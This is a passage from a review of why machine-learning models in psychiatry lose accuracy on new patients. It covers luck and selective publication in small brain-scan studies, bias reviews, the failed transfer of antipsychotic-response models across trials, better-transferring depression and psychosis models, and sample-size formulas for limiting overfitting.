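Luck on a single test is not enough to explain the highest accuracies. In the schizophrenia studies that Schnack and Kahn collected, accuracies of around 90% occurred in samples of up to about 60 people per group. If the true accuracy were 73%, a single test on 100 people would reach 90% less than once in 10,000 attempts. In Flint and colleagues' 1,000 samples of that size, accuracy never exceeded 81%. Something else must have raised the accuracies in the schizophrenia studies, such as leakage, a long search for the best model, or a real difference between the patients in small and large studies.

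### Are small samples easier to classify?

Schnack and Kahn argue that patients in small studies really are more alike than patients in large ones. A team that needs 30 patients can recruit them from one clinic and require a narrow range of ages, a short illness and similar medication, but a team that needs 300 has to relax its criteria and recruit over a wider area. If schizophrenia affects different parts of the brain in different patients, the 30 are more likely to share a single pattern. A model that learns this pattern will be accurate for similar patients and much less accurate for others.

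They express the argument through an effect size d, the gap between the model's average scores for patients and for healthy volunteers, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the cut-off lies halfway between the averages, then

accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 90% requires a d of 2.56. Let f be the fraction of discriminating features that two samples share, meaning the brain differences that help to separate patients from volunteers in both. When a linear model trained on the first sample is tested on the second, only the shared features help, and d falls to f × d. With f = 0.5, it falls from 2.56 to 1.28 and accuracy falls from 90% to 74%, a loss of 16 points.

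A model trained on a mixture of groups loses less accuracy. If a sample combines two equally large uniform groups, d is multiplied by √((1 + f)/2). With f = 0.5, a model that would be 90% accurate in either group alone is about 87% accurate in the mixture. Combining more groups lowers accuracy further, which could produce a steady decline as studies grow. A model trained on the mixture would also transfer better, because it was trained on both kinds of patient.

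In one schizophrenia study, the model relied partly on a difference that was real, not due to chance, but specific to its training sample. Half of the patients in that sample were taking older antipsychotics, which are known to affect the striatum, one of the brain regions the model used. When the researchers removed the striatum from the predictors, accuracy fell by 4 points in the training sample but hardly changed in a second sample, where only 8% of patients took these drugs.

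The wider evidence for the theory is thin. Schnack and Kahn found that accuracy fell by more than 10 points in two smaller studies when the models were tested on independent samples, but by only 1 point in a study with about 120 people per group. They estimated f at about 0.6 for the smaller studies and 0.95 for the large one. But accuracy would also fall on retesting if the small studies' results were due to luck, and one of the two smaller studies used a scanner of a different strength for its second sample. Schnack and Kahn also drew a curve through the published accuracies, assuming that the groups within a large sample share no discriminating features (f = 0), which seems extreme. They chose the curve's settings to illustrate the trend and did not formally fit them. They also accept that selective publication may be part of the explanation.

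Flint and colleagues object that their own small samples were drawn at random from one population, and so were no more uniform than the full dataset, yet still produced very high accuracies. The dummy classifier ignored patients' characteristics. Small samples can therefore produce high accuracies without being unusually uniform. This result doesn't rule out an effect of uniformity in real studies, because random sampling removes the difference in uniformity that Schnack and Kahn propose between small and large samples.

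### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by recruiting new patients who meet the original study's criteria, comparing uniform and mixed samples directly, or reporting every result.

| Test | If luck and selective publication are responsible | If uniform samples are responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a small study's model to new patients who meet the same criteria | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds |
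| Draw uniform and mixed samples of the same size from one large dataset | Average accuracy is the same | Uniform samples score higher |
| Collect the results of every small study, including the unpublished ones | Their advantage disappears | Their advantage remains |

An asymmetric funnel plot is not enough to show publication bias, since small studies would also produce one if their patients were easier to classify. Schnack and Kahn suggest training a model on each of two samples and testing each model on the other sample. Researchers can also compare the two linear models' predictor weights to estimate f. In small samples, however, noise would make the weights differ even if the patients were alike, so researchers would first have to measure the effect of noise, for example by randomly splitting one sample in half.

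Vieira and colleagues came closest to running the third test. They used scans from 956 people at five sites to distinguish first-episode psychosis from health, with four learning methods and three ways of describing the brain, and they reported all 60 results. The average balanced accuracy was about 58%. The smallest site, with 142 people, had the lowest average (52%), and the largest, with 222, had the highest (62%). This is the opposite of the published pattern, as would be expected if selective publication had produced that pattern. But five sites are few, and all had more participants than many published studies, so even the smallest site's participants may not have been especially uniform.

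The same data also contain signs of real differences between sites. The two best results, both about 70%, came from neural networks at different sites. These were the best of 60 results, so they were probably lucky. The networks' accuracy might have been expected to fall towards 58% on new people, but it averaged only about 53% at the other four sites. In one case, a network correctly identified 96.5% of patients at another site but only 8.4% of healthy volunteers, because it labelled almost everyone a patient. A difference in scanners could shift all the scores in this way, even if psychosis affected the brain identically at both sites.

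Luck and selective publication are better supported, because they follow from simple arithmetic and because Flint and colleagues reproduced the scatter in real data. They do not explain every high result, and differences between patients probably add to the decline in accuracy. Winter and colleagues also accept both explanations.

### How much of the literature is exposed?

These brain-scan studies are only part of psychiatric prediction research. Meehan and colleagues reviewed models based mainly on clinical and social information, excluding those based mostly on scans or genes. Their search ran to September 2020 and found 308 models in 228 studies. Using PROBAST, a checklist for flaws in design or analysis that could make a model look better than it is, they judged 94.5% of the models to be at high risk of bias.

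The most common problem in the analysis was too little data for the number of predictors. Meehan and colleagues could estimate events per variable for 238 of the models, and the median was 3.98. Only 27% reached the traditional minimum of 10, and 17% reached 20. At ratios this low, the apparent performance of an ordinary regression can be far too high. None of the 228 studies reported this ratio.

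Good internal validation could at least have revealed the resulting optimism. About three-quarters of the models had some internal validation, but Meehan and colleagues considered it adequate for only 11.4% of all models. Many teams relied on a single random split. Of the 110 models that used cross-validation, only 25 either repeated all selection and tuning within the folds or used predictors chosen in advance. About a fifth of all models (64) were also selected as the best of several algorithms, which adds further optimism.

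Researchers had tested 20.1% of the models on an independent sample. Meehan and colleagues could compare the c-index in the original and independent samples for 49 of these models, and it was lower in the independent sample for 38. The other 11 did as well or better, but only four of their tests included more than 100 people with the outcome, so some of these good results may also have been luck.

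A model rated at high risk of bias can still be right. PROBAST's overall rating is the model's worst rating on any part of the checklist, so one serious flaw is enough to make it high risk. Meehan and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the literature look worse than it is, and that the rules on sample size were written with traditional regression in mind. But the low number of events per variable and the shortage of adequate validation are harder to dismiss, because they do not depend on the overall rating.

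Imaging models, which Meehan and colleagues left out, have similar problems. *Evaluation of Risk of Bias in Neuroimaging-Based Artificial Intelligence Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 555 models for psychiatric diagnosis. It rated 83.1% at high risk of bias and found inadequate sample sizes in 71.7%, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging.

Reviews published in 2026 suggest that the basic problems persist. Costa and colleagues found that only 4 of 22 mental health prediction papers from 2022 and 2023 (18%) used external data for validation, about the same proportion as in the earlier review. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (Walle and Bargshady, 2026) examined 25 studies that combined different kinds of data, such as brain recordings and heart rate. Many reported accuracies above 80%, and the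 reviewers again identified small samples as a threat to reliability. They could not obtain the full text of 79 potentially relevant papers, so the 25 studies may not be typical.

Two narrower reviews report similar problems. *AI at the Bedside of Psychiatry*, a January 2026 meta-analysis of models that distinguish bipolar disorder from ordinary depression, could combine only six studies and notes that several imaging studies had small test samples. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for depression in patients with diabetes* covers 14 studies and reports that a high risk of bias and insufficient external validation were common.

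These reviews are a poor measure of recent progress because they include older studies and do not repeat Meehan and colleagues' measurements on a new set of models. Imaging research shows some evidence of improvement. In *Sampling inequalities affect generalization of neuroimaging-based diagnostic classifiers in psychiatry*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) scored diagnostic models with their own quality checklist and found that later models had better ratings. Higher-rated models also tended to perform worse, perhaps because weak methods had inflated the earlier results, although better studies may also have recruited more varied patients.

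## Do models that pass internal tests work on patients elsewhere?

Few teams test their models on an independent sample, so the evidence comes from a fairly small number of studies, and their results conflict. The Yale team's antipsychotic models, described at the start, did little better than chance in trials they were not trained on. Other models have kept their accuracy across hospitals and countries, and one ranked new patients more accurately than it had ranked the original ones.

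### Five antipsychotic trials

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five trials that enrolled 1,962 patients at 194 sites on four continents. It analysed the 1,513 patients who had symptom ratings at the start and after four weeks. The test was favourable to the models because the trials were much more alike than ordinary clinics are. They all used the same symptom scale and similar measurements, and large companies ran them to strict protocols.

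The researchers used 217 predictors, including age, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, blood tests and the assigned treatment. Some were interaction terms that let a predictor's effect depend on whether the patient received the drug or placebo. The table shows how little information each trial provided for estimating so many effects.

| Trial | Patients | In remission at week 4 | Remissions per predictor |
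|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, first episode | 321 | 152 (47%) | 0.7 |
| Adults, chronic illness (first trial) | 430 | 129 (30%) | 0.6 |
| Adults, chronic illness (second trial) | 481 | 153 (32%) | 0.7 |
| Older adults | 99 | 24 (24%) | 0.1 |
| Teenagers | 182 | 58 (32%) | 0.3 |

They fitted an elastic net, a penalised regression similar to the lasso. For each model they tried 400 combinations of penalty settings and kept the one that did best in ten-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times. They then measured balanced accuracy in four ways.

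| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Significantly better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients as in training | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within a trial | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Model from one trial tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Model from four trials tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The pattern was the same with three other definitions of improvement and with random forests, although the random forests overfitted the training patients even more.

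Some accounts exaggerate both how well the models did internally and how badly they did in other trials. PsychiatryOnline reported that the models "failed to break 50%" in other trials, but the average was 54%. According to the journal's own summary, such models routinely achieve "perfect performance" in one dataset, but the highest figure in the main analysis was 77%, and that was on the training patients. Two of the five models barely passed the internal test, since their cross-validation results were not significantly better than chance.

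### How much of the fall was overfitting?

On their training patients, the models had an advantage of 0.22 over guessing. This fell by 0.12 in cross-validation. The held-out patients came from the same trial as the training patients, so a change of population cannot explain that drop, which is mostly overfitting. The advantage fell by another 0.06 when the models were tested in other trials. Different patients or settings may explain some of this second drop, as may optimism that cross-validation missed.

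Chekroud and colleagues reported the cross-validated result from the same folds they had used to choose among 400 penalty settings, without the outer loop of nested cross-validation. The 0.60 is therefore probably still a little too high, although training on only 90% of each trial's patients would have lowered it slightly.

Overfitting can also do more damage in a different population than in the original one. Suppose that noise in the sample makes the age coefficient of a model trained on the teenagers too high by 0.05 on the log-odds scale for each year. The error hardly matters among teenagers, because their ages differ by only a few years. For a 69-year-old, 54 years older than a typical patient in that trial, it adds 2.7 to the log-odds and raises a predicted 32% chance of remission to 88%. This damage depends on both the noise in the original sample and the change of patients, so subtraction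 cannot divide it between the two causes.

A model's balanced accuracy can fall in a new trial even if it ranks patients as well as before, because balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off. Suppose that a model's scores are half a standard deviation higher on average in patients who remit than in those who do not, which gives an AUC of 0.64. With the cut-off midway between the two groups' averages, balanced accuracy is 60%. If every score in another trial is one standard deviation higher but the cut-off stays the same, sensitivity rises to 89%, specificity falls to 23%, and balanced accuracy drops to 56%, while the AUC remains 0.64. Remission rates in the five trials ranged from 24% to 47%, so badly placed cut-offs could explain some of the fall in balanced accuracy.

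An earlier version of the project also suggests that the models predicted poorly within the trials they were trained on. *Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018) used 125 predictors and defined improvement as a 25% fall in symptom scores. Models trained on half of a trial and tested on the other half had a balanced accuracy between 48% and 60.6%. Models trained on four trials and tested on the fifth had almost the same range, from 48.9% to 58.7%. The half-trial models were at a disadvantage because they had few training patients, but they performed poorly even on patients from the same trial.

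Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, tested more directly whether too many predictors could explain the failure. They obtained data from 18 placebo-controlled trials, including the five that the Yale team had used, and drew training and test patients at random from the whole pool, so the two groups did not differ systematically by trial. The training sets had between 1,032 and 1,414 patients, matching the sizes of those the Yale team had built from four trials.

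With 33 predictors (age, sex, treatment and the 30 items of the symptom scale), an elastic net had an average balanced accuracy of 0.58. Adding 184 columns of random numbers, for a total of 217 predictors, reduced it to 0.54. The accuracy of random forests fell from 0.61 to 0.53 when the researchers added 104 random columns. Adding useless predictors was therefore enough to produce the Yale team's result, without any difference between trials.

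The experiment does not prove that this is what happened. The Yale team's additional predictors were real measurements, and some may have carried a little information. Hieronymus and colleagues also chose their 33 predictors partly because they looked promising in preliminary analyses, which may have made the smaller model look slightly better than it was. They accept that differences between trials may also have contributed.

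Their other results make it unlikely that such differences were the main obstacle. They combined five kinds of model and tested the combination on each of 18 trials after training it on the other 17. In 16 of the 18 tests, accuracy was within the range they would have expected for randomly chosen patients. On three further trials, which had no placebo group, balanced accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.63 in held-out patients from the original pool. They still consider this far too low for clinical use, and warn that the models may rely on something trivial, such as the fact that patients who start with mild symptoms need less improvement to meet the definition of remission.

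Chekroud and colleagues mention overfitting as a risk in their introduction but emphasise other explanations in their discussion. Patients may have differed too much between trials, since a diagnosis of schizophrenia covers people at very different stages of illness. But the models did not transfer reliably even between the most similar trials. The three successful pairs all involved adult trials, and this pattern did not hold consistently under other definitions of improvement.

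Chekroud and colleagues also suggest that the trials lacked the right data or enough of it. None had usable information on patients' social circumstances, which had helped to predict outcomes in an earlier study of first-episode psychosis. Finally, outcomes may depend on details of recruitment or treatment that are the same for everyone within a trial, so a model trained on one trial cannot learn their effect. Chekroud and colleagues note, however, that these details should have differed little between standardised industry trials.

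Pooling four trials would be expected to reduce overfitting, yet it did not improve the results. Overfitting could still explain this, because the pooled training sets had only about two remissions per predictor, and the experiment with random columns shows that this many patients can be too few when most of the predictors are uninformative. The study is good evidence that a model can look accurate on its training patients and be almost useless elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that antipsychotic response depends too heavily on context for any model to transfer.

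### Current depression in nine other samples

In *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) used the same type of regression and had much better results. They trained a model on 366 inpatients with depression at a hospital in Münster, Germany, to estimate how severe each patient's depression was. They began with 76 variables and kept the five that contributed most: neuroticism, extraversion, general functioning, bodily complaints and emotional abuse in childhood.

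In nine other samples totaling about 2,650 people, the correlation between predicted and actual severity was 0.60. It ranged from 0.48 in people from the general population who reported a past diagnosis of depression to 0.73 in routine inpatients at the Münster hospital. The original 76-variable model had a cross-validated correlation of 0.57, so performance did not fall overall. Richter and colleagues convert the 0.60 into "an accuracy of 80%", but this figure comes from a formula for illustrating correlations, not from classifying patients and counting the correct answers.

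Only two of the nine samples had all five predictors. Where a predictor was missing, the researchers gave everyone the median value from the training patients. At one outpatient clinic, bodily complaints were the only predictor available. The four constant values could not affect a correlation, so the model's result there, 0.50, was the correlation between scores for bodily complaints and depression. Depression questionnaires also ask about bodily complaints such as tiredness and poor sleep, so some correlation was almost certain. This is a milder case of the overlap between predictors and outcome in the Lausanne burnout study. The model still transferred without neuroticism and general functioning, its two most influential predictors, but the remaining predictors may overlap with depression too.

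The main test also involved no forecasting, because the researchers measured the predictors and the depression at about the same time. They chose this target because they reasoned that models that could not estimate current symptoms in new places would be unlikely to predict the course of an illness.

The model's forecasts of later severity were less consistent. In five samples with a second assessment after treatment, its predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with later severity overall, but the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.54 in individual samples. The lowest correlation came from the clinic with only one predictor, where treatment had lasted 614 days on average.

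The researchers also trained new models to identify people who were severely depressed both before and after treatment. When they held out one site at a time, balanced accuracy averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.86 across sites. Only 91 of the 790 patients were severely depressed at both points, so chance probably accounts for much of that range.

### Predictions made during treatment

In the Dutch study *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care*, Van Mens, Lokkerbol and colleagues (2023) aimed to warn therapists partway through treatment when a patient was unlikely to improve by at least 8 points (half a standard deviation) on a symptom scale. They used 6,452 records of short treatments, mostly for anxiety or depression, from three organisations. A few patients had more than one record.

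The researchers built a separate lasso model at each of the three organisations, using 163 candidate predictors, and tested it at the other two. The AUC was between 0.77 and 0.80 both at the original organisation and elsewhere. They describe the original figures as internal validation, but they calculated them by applying each finished model to resamples of its own training data, so the figures measure apparent performance. Optimism should be greatest in apparent performance, so it is more impressive that the AUC barely fell at the other organisations.

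Treatment lasted 145 days on average at one organisation and more than 200 at the others, and the mix of diagnoses varied. But all three followed the same protocol for defining and coding the data, and their models relied mainly on the same predictor, the change in symptoms between the start of treatment and the first measurement during it. Its coefficient was between 0.81 and 1.09 per standard deviation, while the next largest in any of the models was 0.39. Van Mens and colleagues suggest that a simple rule based on early change might work nearly as well as the models.

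Early change predicts final change partly because both are differences from the same starting score. Suppose that no patient's condition really changes, and that the first, middle and last scores, B, M and E, vary only through independent measurement errors of the same size. The correlation between early and final change is then

correlation(B − M, B − E) = var(B) / (2 × var(B)) = 0.5

If a patient scores too high by chance at the first assessment, both later scores will probably be lower, and the patient will seem to have improved early and stayed better. This pattern occurs everywhere, so a model that learns it will transfer and is not overfitted. Real improvement surely explains part of the Dutch result, but some of its stability may come from regression to the mean.

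Van Mens and colleagues illustrate the model's usefulness with a therapist who has 30 patients, 10 of whom will not improve. A model imported from another organisation would flag 15 patients, including 8 of the 10. For the other 7 flagged patients, the suggested discussion about changing treatment would be unnecessary. The model cannot help choose a treatment at the start because it needs the early measurement.

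Results for antidepressants varied with the outcome being predicted. *Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome with antidepressant medications* (Nunez, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) trained models on about 3,000 patients from STAR*D, a large American trial, and tested them on 180 from CAN-BIND-1, a Canadian study. The models used 100 predictors available in both studies, including symptoms at week two. Remission meant a score of 5 or less on a self-rated depression scale after eight or nine weeks, and response meant a fall of at least half in that score.

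A random forest predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 72% in cross-validation and 74% in the Canadian patients. For response, balanced accuracy fell from 70% to 65%, and the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.69. Remission may be easier to predict because it depends on an absolute score, and a patient who already has mild symptoms at week two is close to the threshold. Response also depends on the starting score.

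The Canadian sample included only 43 remissions and 63 responses, which gives each balanced accuracy a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. The changes of 2 and 5 points could therefore be due to chance, although the fall in AUC for response is about twice its standard error and is harder to attribute to chance. Nunez and colleagues treat even small differences as statistically significant because their results varied little over 100 repetitions. But those repetitions used the same 180 patients, so they do not show how much the results would vary in another sample.

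### Psychosis

The closest counterexample to the Yale study is *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, which also covers response to antipsychotics. The researchers trained models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis, then tested each group's models on the other group. Balanced accuracy for predicting remission after three months was 62.4% to 69% in cross-validation and 63.5% to 65.7% in the other group. The models used only clinical and social information, and reduced versions with eight or nine predictors still performed significantly better than chance.

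These models were trained on patients at one stage of illness and tested on patients at a very different stage, the kind of difference that Chekroud and colleagues thought might make a model fail. Accuracy was modest in both groups, but the models kept most of it in the second.

Longer forecasts have had mixed results. In *Individualized prediction of three- and six-year outcomes of psychosis*, de Nijs, Burger and colleagues (2021) followed 523 Dutch patients and predicted whether their symptoms would be in remission and whether they would be functioning well. Balanced accuracy was between 62% and 68% in nested cross-validation, and fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points when the researchers trained models on three of the four sites and tested them on the fourth.

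This was internal-external cross-validation, because all four sites belonged to one study with a shared protocol. It is an easier test than external validation, though the review *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* (Mok, Cheng and Chu, 2025) classifies it as external. Results at individual sites ranged from 53.0% to 69.7%. The site groups had only 48 to 139 patients, and chance alone would produce a spread about that wide, so the study cannot show whether the models really worked better at some sites than at others.

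de Nijs and colleagues also borrowed a list of predictors that had worked best in a European trial of first-episode psychosis, where the outcomes were measured after 4 and 52 weeks. They retrained models with these 22 to 24 predictors on their own patients. The average balanced accuracy was about 61%, compared with 65% for the predictors they had selected themselves. Much of the useful information was therefore common to both studies, although this tested the choice of predictors and not a finished model.

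Accuracy fell much further in the review's other example. In *A multivariate cognitive approach to predict social functioning in recent onset psychosis*, Walter, Wenzel and colleagues used cognitive tests to predict social functioning. According to Mok and colleagues, balanced accuracy fell from 78.9% in the 70 training patients to 59.3% in 54 patients from a trial of cognitive training. Overfitting is a likely cause with so few training patients. But Walter and colleagues also report that social functioning varied little in the second group, which would lower even a good model's measured accuracy. With 54 patients, the standard error of the second figure is nearly 7 points, so the true accuracy there could be close to 50% or above 70%.

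A poorly placed cut-off can contribute to a model's loss of accuracy in new patients. *Multivariate pattern analysis of brain structure predicts functional outcome* used brain scans to predict which people with schizophrenia would be functioning well after a course of cognitive training. In nested cross-validation, sensitivity was 72.2% and specificity 66.7%. In an independent group, sensitivity rose to 90.9% but specificity fell to 33.3%, so balanced accuracy fell from 69.4% to 62.1%. The model assigned most patients in this group to the same category. A different cut-off might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but using these patients to choose it would have made the test less independent.

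### When different patients make a sound model look better or worse

The mix of patients, or case mix, can change a model's AUC even if every prediction is correct. People whose risks range from 5% to 80% are easier to rank than people whose risks all lie between 20% and 30%. If a model's log-odds are correct and normally distributed with the same standard deviation in patients with and without the outcome, that standard deviation takes the place of d in the earlier formula, AUC = Φ(d / √2). A standard deviation of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, and 0.5 gives 0.64. The same correct model could therefore have a much lower AUC in a hospital that admits only the most severely ill patients than in a general clinic.

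A model's AUC can fall at a new site because the patients there are more alike, even if its predictions are right. The calibration slope helps to distinguish this from overfitting, because it stays at 1 in this case. Overfitting usually lowers both the AUC and the slope, but a change in how predictors relate to the outcome can do so too.

Case mix can also raise performance. In *Transdiagnostic early warning score for psychiatric hospitalisation* (*BMJ Mental Health*, 2025), Taquet, Fazel and Rush developed a model to estimate the risk of psychiatric admission within six months. They trained it on 30,493 patients from 15 American mental health centres and tested it on 6,556 from five others with older data. Its predictors were age, gender, diagnosis, and the average level and instability of clinicians' ratings of illness severity and functioning. The Mental Elf's *Predicting psychiatric hospitalisation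 using routinely-collected measures* describes the study.

The c-index was 0.74 (confidence interval 0.72 to 0.76) in internal validation and 0.80 (0.78 to 0.82) at the five test centres. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise. A model with so few predictors and so many training patients should have overfitted little, which explains why performance did not fall but not why it rose. The rise probably comes from a difference between the two groups of centres, such as more varied patients or clearer reasons for admission at the test centres.

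The researchers also tested a version that accounted for each centre's admission rate, and its c-index was 0.84. A new clinic could benefit from this version only if it knew its own admission rate. Part of the gain may come from ranking patients at centres with high admission rates above patients at centres with low ones, which does not help clinicians decide which of their own patients need attention.

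The two c-indexes, Richter and colleagues' correlations and the Dutch AUCs would not show if predicted risks were too high for everyone. The Yale team's balanced accuracy is more sensitive to such shifts, so comparing the published figures directly exaggerates the difference between the failures and the successes.

### What the successful models had in common

Balanced accuracy is available or easy to calculate for most of these studies, and it allows a rougher but fairer comparison. The figures for Van Mens and colleagues are averages of the sensitivities and specificities they report. Their original figures measure apparent performance, while those from the other studies come from cross-validation or, for Walter and colleagues, from the training cohort.

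| Study and outcome | Information from during treatment | Original patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Mens and colleagues: lack of improvement | Yes | 71% to 74% | 70% to 73% |
| Nunez and colleagues: remission | Yes | 72% | 74% |
| Nunez and colleagues: response | Yes | 70% | 65% |
| *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*: remission | No | 62% to 69% | 64% to 66% |
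| de Nijs and colleagues: remission and functioning | No | 62% to 68% | 60% to 65% |
| Chekroud and colleagues: remission | No | 56% to 67% | 48% to 61% |
| Walter and colleagues: social functioning | No | 79% | 59% |

The models that used data collected during treatment did best on other patients, with balanced accuracies between 65% and 74%. No model that relied on data from the start of treatment averaged more than 66%. An early change in symptoms is a strong predictor, and it is already part of the outcome the model predicts. Estimating current severity from related questionnaires is even easier. A strong signal helps a model transfer to other patients because even a modest sample is enough to estimate the signal's coefficient well, and chance patterns are small by comparison.

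Using few predictors also helps but isn't essential. Richter and colleagues used five and the admission model used only a handful, but Van Mens and colleagues started with 163 and Nunez and colleagues used 100. These larger models had more patients. The Dutch organisations had 3 to 6 patients with the outcome for each candidate predictor, and the STAR*D models had about 13, compared with less than one in each of the Yale team's trials. The Dutch ratio is below the usual rule of thumb, but early change was a strong predictor, and this and the lasso's penalty probably made up for the shortage.

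Consistent measurement is probably necessary for a model to transfer, but not sufficient. The Dutch organisations shared a data protocol, and Nunez and colleagues kept only predictors they could match between the two studies. Richter and colleagues converted scores from three depression questionnaires to a common scale. But the Yale team's models failed to transfer even though the team's trials were at least as uniform as any of these.

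There are too few studies to separate these influences properly. The successful models tended to have both easier targets and more patients per predictor. Teams whose models failed in a second dataset may also have been less likely to publish, as appears to have happened with small brain-scan studies. The experiment by Hieronymus and colleagues is more informative than comparisons between studies because it changed only the number of useless predictors.

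All these tests also leave out patients whose outcomes nobody recorded, so a model can pass at every site without being tested on the patients most likely to drop out of care. Van Mens and colleagues excluded 26,912 treatment records, four times as many as they analysed, because symptom measurements were missing. The excluded patients were similar in age, sex, diagnosis and initial severity, but their outcomes may still have differed. In the Dutch psychosis study, the 577 people without complete follow-up had worse symptoms and functioning at the start than the 523 who remained.

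### What one external test can prove

Chekroud and colleagues conclude that people should be sceptical of any predictive model that has not been tested on an independent sample. Their results also show why one such test is not enough. They applied the same method to the same disorder in 20 combinations of training and test trial, and it performed significantly better than chance in three. A team with access to only one combination could have reported either a successful or a failed external validation, depending on which one it had.

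A model's result in a new place reflects its average performance across places, the particular features of that place, and chance in which patients were sampled. One external test cannot separate these three influences, but tests in many places can if each is large enough. The nine samples that Richter and colleagues used make this possible, which is unusual in psychiatry. However, these samples were mostly German, and nearly all the participants had volunteered for research, so people in closed wards or at high risk of suicide were probably underrepresented.

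Researchers draw different conclusions about what to do next. Van Mens and colleagues think their results support building a model at one organisation and using it at others. Richter and colleagues also think a ready-made model can work across psychiatric services, but stress that theirs is not ready for clinical decisions. Chekroud and colleagues suggest the more limited approach of developing a model within one large health system, testing it on later patients from the same system, and using it there. The test of suicide models on later visits to seven American health systems had this design.

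The argument for local testing is that a clinic needs to know whether a model works for its own patients. Good results in Münster or Toronto are only indirect evidence of that, and failure there may be irrelevant. Testing on the clinic's later patients also avoids many differences in measurement and treatment between sites, and can show whether performance is changing over time. Large health systems have enough patients to repeat the test regularly.

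But a small clinic may need years to record enough outcomes, especially rare ones such as suicide, for a useful test. Until then, it has to rely on evidence from elsewhere. Chekroud and colleagues acknowledge that a model developed and tested in one population may fail in another, so local success would not justify selling the model to other hospitals. A local test would also miss diagnostic mistakes that the clinic's doctors keep making, such as the OCD misdiagnoses described earlier.

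## What can model builders do to limit overfitting?

Model builders determine much of the risk of overfitting before fitting the model, when they decide which predictors to consider and how many patients to include.

### Choosing predictors before seeing the outcomes

A model builder can choose a short list of predictors from earlier research and clinical knowledge before checking how any of them relates to the outcome in the new data. Chance patterns in the sample then cannot influence which predictors enter the model, and the model has fewer coefficients that could fit noise.

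Fusar-Poli and colleagues built their model of psychosis onset this way, choosing age, gender, ethnicity and broad diagnosis on the basis of meta-analyses. They then refitted it with two kinds of penalised regression, the lasso and ridge, which shrink the coefficients. In patients from other parts of the trust, the c-index was 0.791 for the ordinary regression, 0.789 for the lasso and 0.788 for ridge. All three models used the same hand-picked predictors, so although they present this as a comparison of clinical knowledge with machine learning, it is better evidence that penalties add little when there are 56 events per parameter. The main evidence for choosing predictors in advance comes from the simulations of data-driven selection described earlier.

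Choosing predictors from prior knowledge can also pass overfitting from one study to the next. If several small studies kept only their significant predictors, a builder who copies those predictors will copy some that were significant by chance. Meehan and colleagues recommend that teams register their analysis plan, including the predictors, in advance, which makes it harder to choose predictors from the data and then justify them from the literature.

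Many teams use earlier research to narrow the list of candidate predictors, then apply a method such as lasso regression to select among them. Costa and colleagues left out 16 variables that applied only after birth and 52 that earlier research gave them no reason to include, such as whether a woman owned or rented her home. That left 15 candidates, a modest number for a sample of 5,372 women, and a lasso regression kept 9 of them. A history of mental health problems added 2.89 points to the predicted score on the 30-point depression scale, while being ten years older lowered it by 0.3.

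### How many patients a model needs

Rules of thumb such as ten events per variable ignore how strong the predictors are. In 2019, Riley, Snell and colleagues, in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, derived a formula that takes this into account. They started from an approximation for S, the calibration slope that an ordinary, unpenalised regression can expect in new patients:

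S = 1 − p / LR

Here p is the number of candidate parameters, and LR is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better the model fits its training data than a model with no predictors. A useless parameter raises LR by about 1 on average, so p/LR is roughly the share of the improvement that comes from noise.

Nobody knows LR before a study starts, but it depends on the number of patients, n, and on the Cox-Snell R-squared, a version of R-squared that also works for yes-or-no outcomes:

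LR = −n × ln(1 − apparent R²)

Overfitting makes the apparent R² too high. Multiplying it by S gives approximately the R² to expect in new patients. Combining these steps and solving for n gives

n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

where R² is now the value expected in new patients and S is the slope the builder wants, usually 0.9. The table shows the approximate number of patients needed for that slope.

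| Expected R² | Patients for 20 parameters | Patients for 217 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,500 | 38,000 |
| 0.10 | 1,700 | 18,400 |
| 0.20 | 800 | 8,600 |

An R² of 0.10 is better than it looks, because Cox-Snell R² cannot reach 1 for a yes-or-no outcome. Its maximum is 0.71 when 30% of patients have the outcome and 0.11 when 1% do. At a 30% outcome rate, an R² of 0.10 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.70.

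The Yale team had 217 predictors and a total of 1,513 patients across all five antipsychotic trials. At an R² of 0.10, that many patients would support 17 parameters, and a single trial of 300 would support three. These figures are only a rough measure of the shortage of patients, because the team used penalised regression, which the formula does not cover. Most model builders in psychiatry have to work with an existing dataset, and they can use the formula to calculate how many candidate parameters it will support.

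The formula also shows why no fixed number of events per parameter works for every model. The 1,700 patients in the table provide 8.5 events per parameter if 10% have the outcome and 25.5 if 30% do. The maximum R² is lower for the rarer outcome, so an R² of 0.10 represents a stronger model, and stronger models overfit less. In two worked examples from Riley and colleagues, one model needed 4.8 events per parameter and the other needed 23.

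Riley, Ensor and colleagues used the formula as one of four steps in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (2020). The other three steps calculate how many patients are needed to estimate the overall risk precisely, to keep the average error in predicted risks small, and to limit the optimism in the model's fit. The minimum sample size is the largest of the four results.

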